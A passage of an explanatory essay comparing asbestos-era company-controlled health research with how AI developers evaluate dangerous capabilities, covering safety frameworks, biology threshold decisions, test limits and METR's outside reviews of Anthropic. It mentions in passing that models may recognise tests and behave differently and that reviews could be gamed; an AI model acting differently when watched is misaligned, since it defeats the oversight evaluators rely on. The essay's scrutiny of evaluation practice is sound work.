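Independent publication made the Rochdale result public in 1955, but the company still determined which workers Doll could study. His study covered only one factory and only people in the company's records. In 1965 a company medical officer resigned, partly because the company would not let him publish mesothelioma cases. In 1971 another company doctor told Selikoff about several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that were missing from the published studies.

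The inspector, the South African doctors and Selikoff had their own sources of data, so they could choose their questions, recheck their cases and publish without asking the industry. Of the seven stages of a safety test, independent ownership of the data made the most difference, because it made several of the other stages hard for a company to control.

The limits of company data were still a problem in the 1980s. In 1982 the campaigner Nancy Tait, whose husband had died of mesothelioma, forecast about 75,000 asbestos deaths in Britain over the next 30 years, many of them outside the asbestos industry. She argued that an Oxford forecast of 50,000 had relied on industry data. Doll and Peto privately told Turner & Newall that they doubted there would be an epidemic, and Peto called Tait's information "worthless" for measuring the risk in particular jobs. The company passed these comments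 to the government through the industry's lobby group.

In 1995 Peto published new projections that were at least three or four times as high as the 50,000 deaths he had once thought exaggerated. About a quarter of the deaths in his study were among building and maintenance workers. He agreed that concentrating on asbestos factories had been a mistake, but said this was clear only in hindsight.

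## How does an AI developer decide whether its model is dangerous?

Doctors could study asbestos disease without an asbestos company's permission, because hospitals had patients and a union had membership records. But outsiders need the developer's permission to test a new AI model before its release, so the decision about whether the model is dangerous depends heavily on rules the company wrote for itself.

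### Three safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach, and applied its thresholds to a new model in August.

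At all three companies, senior staff decide whether a model has reached a threshold and what protection it needs. The table shows who handles each of the seven stages of a safety test and who handles changes to the policy itself.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Writes its own thresholds | Writes its own, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Writes its own |
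| Designing the study | Own staff, with outside specialists for some tests | Own staff | Own staff |
| Running it | Own staff and recruited participants | Own staff, and outside testers if OpenAI thinks a release needs them | Own staff, and outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| Interpreting it | Own staff | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Own staff |
| Owning the data | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
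| Publishing | A report on each major model, and regular risk reports with some redactions | Test results with each major release | Reports on its models |
| Deciding what to do | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Changing the policy | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Google |

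Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, chooses some of the company's directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends a decision, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

These arrangements divide the work among different people, which makes it harder for one product manager to approve a model alone. But almost all of those people work for the company or sit on its board. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes Anthropic's risk reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's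 own reporting.

### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide how dangerous the underlying model was.

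The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with existing weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers new ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of an earlier decision, says the test for CB-2 is whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon.

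Anthropic already treated its strongest models as having CB-1 abilities, so the harder question was whether they had reached CB-2, and it had become harder to answer over the year. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either. Later that month it released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results, said that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

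Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having people use it on two stand-in projects, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth metals. Each project had 16 participants, some in teams of experts, and graders scored their reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Some of the results suggested a large jump in ability. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. If 15 working days is about 120 hours, participants were working at more than seven times their usual speed.

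Other results had hardly changed. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, meaning whether the plan would work. The graders also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited papers only superficially related to the problem and overstated the originality of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

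This conclusion is reasonable given how Anthropic defines the threshold. A tool can make an expert seven times faster without replacing the expert, and an attacker gains little from quickly producing a plan that won't work. Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion, though he often criticises Anthropic's safety decisions and disputed another one about the same model.

Anthropic had a feasibility score of 3 but, as Mowshowitz complains, had not stated what score would count as crossing the threshold. It was unclear whether a 5 would have been enough, or a 4 if the estimated time saved had doubled again. Someone at the company still had to weigh the estimated time saved, which had risen sharply, against the feasibility score, which had stayed low, and a different group of careful people might have weighed them differently. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability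 before it happened.

The figures of 15 days and 27 participants are based on opinions about how the work would have gone without the model, which are weaker evidence than the results of a comparison group. The feasibility score, by contrast, may be too low. Teams reported serious operational problems, some of which came from the software around the model rather than the model itself, so a team with better tools might have written a more feasible plan.

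The outside review of Mythos 5.1 had found the same dependence on people's impressions. The decision about that model relied mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts used it and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic had introduced in May. The reviewers called for tests by third parties.

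*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic had added protections against help with novel weapons to its June models even though it judged that they fell short of CB-2. The essay proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model removes. A company could then say something specific about a model that saves experts three weeks but can't produce a workable plan.

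### How hard to try

The software problems in the Mythos trial are an example of an elicitation problem. A capable model may still fail because it lacks a search tool, runs out of time or misreads the instructions. It may also refuse because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. To deal with refusals, testers often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less safety training. Anthropic used one to test how well Opus 5.5 could plan a covert influence campaign.

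It is unclear how much testing is enough. A tester may have a few weeks, while a determined group of attackers could spend months finding better prompts or connecting the model to specialised software. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its discussion of misaligned models, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

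Even in a well-run test, a few failures are limited evidence that a model can't perform a dangerous task. Suppose a model attempts the task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 14 per cent, the chance of 20 failures would be 0.86 to the power of 20, or about 5 per cent. At the usual one-sided 95 per cent confidence level, the test therefore rules out success rates above about 14 per cent, but not lower ones.

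That is a high rate for a task related to mass death. An attacker with a 14 per cent chance on each attempt would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, provided he could tell success from failure. To bring the bound below 1 per cent, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. That is feasible for a computer task that software can mark, but not if a panel of biologists has to read a long report for every attempt.

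These calculations also assume that the 20 attempts were independent and that an attacker would use the model the way the testers did. If the model failed every time because it lacked one tool, even 300 failures would be very weak evidence of what it could do with that tool.

### Which tasks, and what score?

The safer tasks that stand in for making a weapon vary in how closely they resemble it, and tests that resemble it more closely are more dangerous to run. A virology exam is cheap and easy to repeat, but it measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. Designing and growing bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, is a closer substitute because it takes some of the same skills as designing and growing a virus that infects people.

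A novice who is likely to complete each step of a project with a model's help may still fail to complete the whole project. If there are ten steps and he has a 90 per cent chance of completing each, he has only a 35 per cent chance of completing all ten. But real people can repeat a failed step or ask somebody for help, and a test that stops at the first mistake would miss this.

The tester must then decide what score is worrying. One common choice is the score of human experts. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that the model scored 0.574 on a virology test, 2.6 times the experts' 0.221. Anthropic did not think the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold, because answering hard questions about viruses is only part of what a weapons expert does. That is a fair point, but it means that beating the experts, which sounded alarming when people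 designed such tests, is not enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

Vague pass marks are common in the industry. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks. It scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, covering how each company identified, analysed, treated and governed risks. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent.

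SaferAI found that the companies generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, and did not specify a level of ability at which they would pause development. Nuclear and aviation regulators do set such limits, so the first criticism is serious. But engineers can estimate the probability of reactor and aircraft failures from long records, and no such record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks. A company could set a limit such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and have no reliable way to tell whether its model exceeded it. SaferAI also rated the companies' documents, not their conduct, and Anthropic and Google have both rewritten their documents since.

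### When the model passes everything

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. A developer that used low scores as its evidence of safety then loses that evidence. When Anthropic (2026) explained why it rewrote its policy in February, it said its models now knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests it had used to rule out danger. It said it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

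A developer in this position can build a harder test, which takes time. It can rely more on expert judgement, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. Or it can assume the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out, though it had not established, that the model had crossed an earlier threshold for weapons.

OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold, the highest one. It based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and expert assessments, and published it the day after reaching it. A Critical rating calls for safeguards even during development, so this was an expensive conclusion for OpenAI to reach about its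 own product. The announcement is good evidence that company-run tests can produce unwelcome results.

A developer that follows the rule "assume the worst if you can't rule it out" has to show that its model isn't dangerous, while one that follows "act once we judge that the threshold has been crossed" can wait for evidence that it is. For a borderline model, the choice between these rules can matter more than any test score. But the strict safeguards that come with assuming the worst will block some legitimate research, because biologists who study vaccines ask many of the same questions as someone making a weapon.

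### Testing people in a laboratory

Tests of models do not show whether a model's answers would help someone at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized uplift trial that addressed this question. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have access to AI models or only to the internet. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.

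In the AI group, 5.2 per cent of people (about four of 77) completed the core set of tasks, which was the study's main measure, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five of 76) in the internet group. The difference was far from statistically significant. Despite the models' extensive biological knowledge, using them over a summer had not turned beginners into competent virologists.

But the models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the AI could have cut the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it without the trial detecting the difference. The results on individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and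 estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

An uplift trial provides more relevant evidence than an exam, but it takes much longer. The results came out about six months after the trial ended, and they apply to models from the middle of 2025. They provide little evidence about whether Mythos 5.2, a far more capable model, would help a novice. They also don't directly apply to CB-2, which concerns expert teams and new weapons. Anthropic cited this delay as a reason for rewriting its policy, saying that it had supported a long laboratory trial but that more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

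A developer that wants timely evidence must therefore rely mainly on tests of the model and short exercises with people. The strongest evidence will usually be about a model the developer has already replaced, but the trial is still useful as a check on the quicker tests. If a model scores very well on a virology exam but novices who use it barely improve, the danger from novices is lower than the exam score implies, at least for that generation of models.

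### Rewriting a threshold as a model approaches it

A developer writes its own thresholds, so it can also change them. The clearest example is Anthropic's revision of its CB-2 threshold, reported in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, compares the old and new wording. The old description focused on a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model that could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification and not a substantive change.

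A few weeks later, Anthropic released the card for Mythos 5. The CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could "significantly help" well-resourced attackers. That phrase sounds closer to the old description than to the new one, though it doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which was also about new weapons specifically. But helping an expert is different from replacing one, and the difference matters for reading the November results for Mythos 5.2. The estimated 15 working days saved is evidence that the model can help experts, even though its low feasibility scores are evidence against its being able to replace them.

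Anthropic may well have been right to change the wording. Almost any good reference tool helps experts to some degree, so a threshold based on assistance could eventually catch every capable model without distinguishing the dangerous ones. The people who wrote the early thresholds were guessing about systems that did not yet exist. But a company that clarifies a rule just before a close case can't expect outsiders to fully trust the clarification. Reporting the result under both wordings would have let readers see whether the change affected the outcome. The August risk report lists this change alongside an updated threshold for automating AI research.

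Anthropic made the larger revision in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to hold back a model that lacked the safeguards its abilities required. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the industry, and relied less on fixed thresholds and more on an overall argument about risk. Anthropic's reasons included the ambiguity of its tests, the slow progress of government regulation, and the possibility that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards at the highest levels without help.

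*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped to develop the original idea with METR in 2023, describes the old approach as a way to push companies to build protections quickly. If a company says it is unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until certain protections exist, it has a strong reason to build them. The commitment puts much less pressure on the company if its staff expect it to revise the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

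GovAI's analysts thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not keep. But they worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without being as transparent. Both points seem right. An unrealistic promise misleads the public about what a company will do, but dropping it also shows that the company's next promise can change.

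OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to focus more sharply on the risks that mattered most and to give clearer guidance on how to evaluate them, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Among other changes, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's categories and said it would handle that risk through its other policies. It had rated several of its models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have prevented their release. In May 2026, OpenAI included risk tiers for a related danger, harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements.

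### If a competitor has weaker safeguards

A developer can weaken the safeguards it requires for dangerous models without changing the threshold at which they apply. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that the reduction will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

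Anthropic's earlier policy similarly allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little to the risk. In that case, the company promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3, as adopted in February, committed Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was both leading the race and convinced that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

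There is a sound argument for such clauses. If anyone can download a competitor's unprotected model that gives good advice on making a weapon, an attacker will use it, and strict safeguards on the developer's own model will mostly inconvenience honest biologists. The argument is weaker when the competitor's model is somewhat less capable, costs more or is hard to obtain, because some attackers would still prefer the better model. To judge how much difference this makes, the developer has to estimate how dangerous both models are, and it will know much less about its competitor's model than about its own.

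OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the competitor limits how far its safeguards can fall, but they could fall again if another company releases something with even less protection. Suppose one company's safeguards block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 90 per cent. The first company could drop to 91 per cent and still be more protective, although nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent such a large reduction, but OpenAI's own staff would decide whether the reduction met that requirement.

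## What have outside reviewers found when they checked a developer's decision?

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. A doubling would have crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. In November it concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, a month before the public statement.

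### A threshold for faster AI research

This threshold covers what the developer can do with a model, while most danger thresholds cover what an attacker could do with it. If AI helps a company build better AI, which then helps even more, models could gain abilities faster than anyone can test them or agree on safeguards.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she was writing in a personal capacity and took no part in the assessment.) Anthropic reaches the threshold when both of these hold:

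1. It observes or expects that its models' overall abilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI's automation of research plausibly explains the acceleration, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

If a model's score on some index of ability used to rise by ten points a year, it would now have to rise by twenty. The first condition includes expected progress, so Anthropic can also declare that the threshold has been crossed based on a forecast, before any model has shown the doubling.

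To double overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra treats a model's ability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the company's methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, better methods must contribute three units, three times as many as before, to raise the total from two to four. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour.

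Cotra adds that the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, and guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need a speed-up of about 10 times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, but both are uncertain, because Cotra's depends on a very simple model and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

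### The February report and METR's review

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, like any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. In a review published on 8 May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to about 17 per cent of all staff might disagree. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and one answer is 6 per cent of a sample of 16.

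METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic had focused its argument on whether a model could fully automate research, and had missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without this extra evidence. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence about a widely available model, but it would be weak evidence about a model that a company kept to itself.

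The review had some effect. METR published one version of its review about the report as it first received it and another about the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers and other measurements that might reveal acceleration earlier.

Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the February report, but the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but a summary of unpublished data has no marks to show what was left out.

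### The public and private August reports

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production software. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence now that its models had saturated its best tests of research tasks.

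Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the company's report but had not done so. METR, however, received a private version of the report for its own project.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

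The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and the company had some reason to think the real figure was lower. But a reader could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, and had no way to know that Anthropic thought the speed-up might already have passed two. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind. A fair summary would have been that Anthropic could not tell whether the threshold had been crossed. Under a rule of assuming the worst when it can't be ruled out, that would have been enough to treat it as crossed.

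### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about six months of one person's work. METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. METR used most of them to analyse the data.

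*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. Anthropic provided forecasts for a future model. It also gave METR the dates when unreleased models became available to most employees, so METR could place them on the same timeline as released models. METR did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

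Anthropic could refuse individual requests and narrow METR's inquiry. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the cancellation is not evidence of a bad result.

METR's overall judgement was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, though not all. The published figures were:

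| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's judgement from all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that included other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the total uncertainty because it allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses, which gave results as low as 1.1, fitted the data about equally well.

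METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to these tests than other companies' models are. Adding data on newer, unreleased models, which outsiders could get only from Anthropic, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump with the first Mythos model and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that explanation less plausible.

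METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

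The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, agrees that the central finding is significant but cautions that it may not apply to more complex work. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

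On 5 November METR published its assessment together with a review of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said that they had plausibly already crossed the "early warning threshold".

These two judgements are compatible, because a company can be improving its models at twice the old rate while its current models are still unable to cause a catastrophe. An early warning is meant to leave time to prepare before later models can.

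Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. One reason to prefer METR's more cautious wording is that the baselines differ. Under the policy, Anthropic compares its progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 20 per cent higher than METR's baseline, twice METR's baseline would be only about 1.7 times the policy's.

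The share credited to AI also matters. If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. That would meet the condition as Cotra describes it, because AI only has to be a plausible explanation for the acceleration. It would fall short if the condition required AI alone to double the pace.

In early November, Anthropic stated in documents for a planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that it had already met the threshold in July.

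METR may have influenced this decision, since Anthropic had to read the assessment before publication to decide what to redact. But Anthropic had the same data and more, and had warned investors before METR's findings came out.

If the threshold was crossed in July, as METR suspected, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it. In that time, a company working at twice its old speed makes as much progress as it used to make in nearly eight months.

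### What Anthropic removed

The agreement for the November assessment let Anthropic redact any information that was not public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators were free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

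The missing material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast the company's methods were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted points were hard to describe without revealing them.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

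Anthropic's reason, which METR recorded without endorsing, deserves to be taken seriously. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help its competitors do the same, and a faster race is part of what the threshold is meant to flag. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so an outsider cannot tell which passages it would have removed for safety alone.

Readers can see and dispute the estimates based on test scores, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for METR's belief that AI caused most of the acceleration, as Cotra notes. Readers therefore have to rely almost entirely on METR's word about the threshold's second condition. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read the same files differently.

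Anthropic's terms for METR varied during the autumn. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes. METR had negotiated the terms of that review before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators.

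| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact any part or veto publication, but did neither |
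| Research-speed assessment, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic's veto power in October resembled the power that asbestos companies reserved in their 1936 agreement with Saranac, but Anthropic did not use it, and METR disclosed it to readers. By November, METR had seen far more of Anthropic's data, so there was more for Anthropic to remove.

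Earlier in the year, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It read the original text, assessed the redactions against four criteria and asked the company more than two dozen questions. Readers who can't see a passage can at least learn from such a review whether an outsider thought removing it was justified.

### The dispute over METR's independence

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it lacked independence, staff and authority.

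On METR's independence, Gyges quotes its disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, which are worth money.

The argument about METR's donors is less direct. The philanthropy Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the research centre that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR appears mostly to have ended that financial connection, but it later received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the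 money for METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR probably does not depend on any single $10 million grant. The total doesn't show how many of its donors have a stake in AI companies.

METR had about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Gyges thought that only a few of the 35 worked directly on evaluating models. Anthropic could also end the arrangement whenever it liked, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

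Anthropic published its own criteria a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wrote that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including how such tests can go wrong, and should be independent, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The METR team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

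METR meets some parts of this standard better than others. It takes no fee, which removes the most obvious financial pressure. But it depends operationally on the companies, because it can't assess their internal research without their cooperation. It acknowledged in November that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and the developers want to hire those people.

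METR's published conclusions are the best answer to Gyges. In May it said Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion, and in November it said Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold the company had publicly said it was below. An evaluator that existed only to provide cover would probably not have published either finding.

Even so, the November result was only partly bad news for Anthropic. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company was also preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress can attract investors as well as alarm regulators. A finding that Anthropic had strong reasons to deny would be a harder test of METR's independence.

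Gyges is more convincing about staff and authority. The equivalent of two and a half people could study one question in depth, but not everything a company of thousands was doing. They also lacked authority, as the cancelled check on computing power shows. METR itself said after its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The assessments are therefore good evidence when a company cooperates, but much weaker evidence when it wants to deceive the reviewers.

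### Outside checks at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

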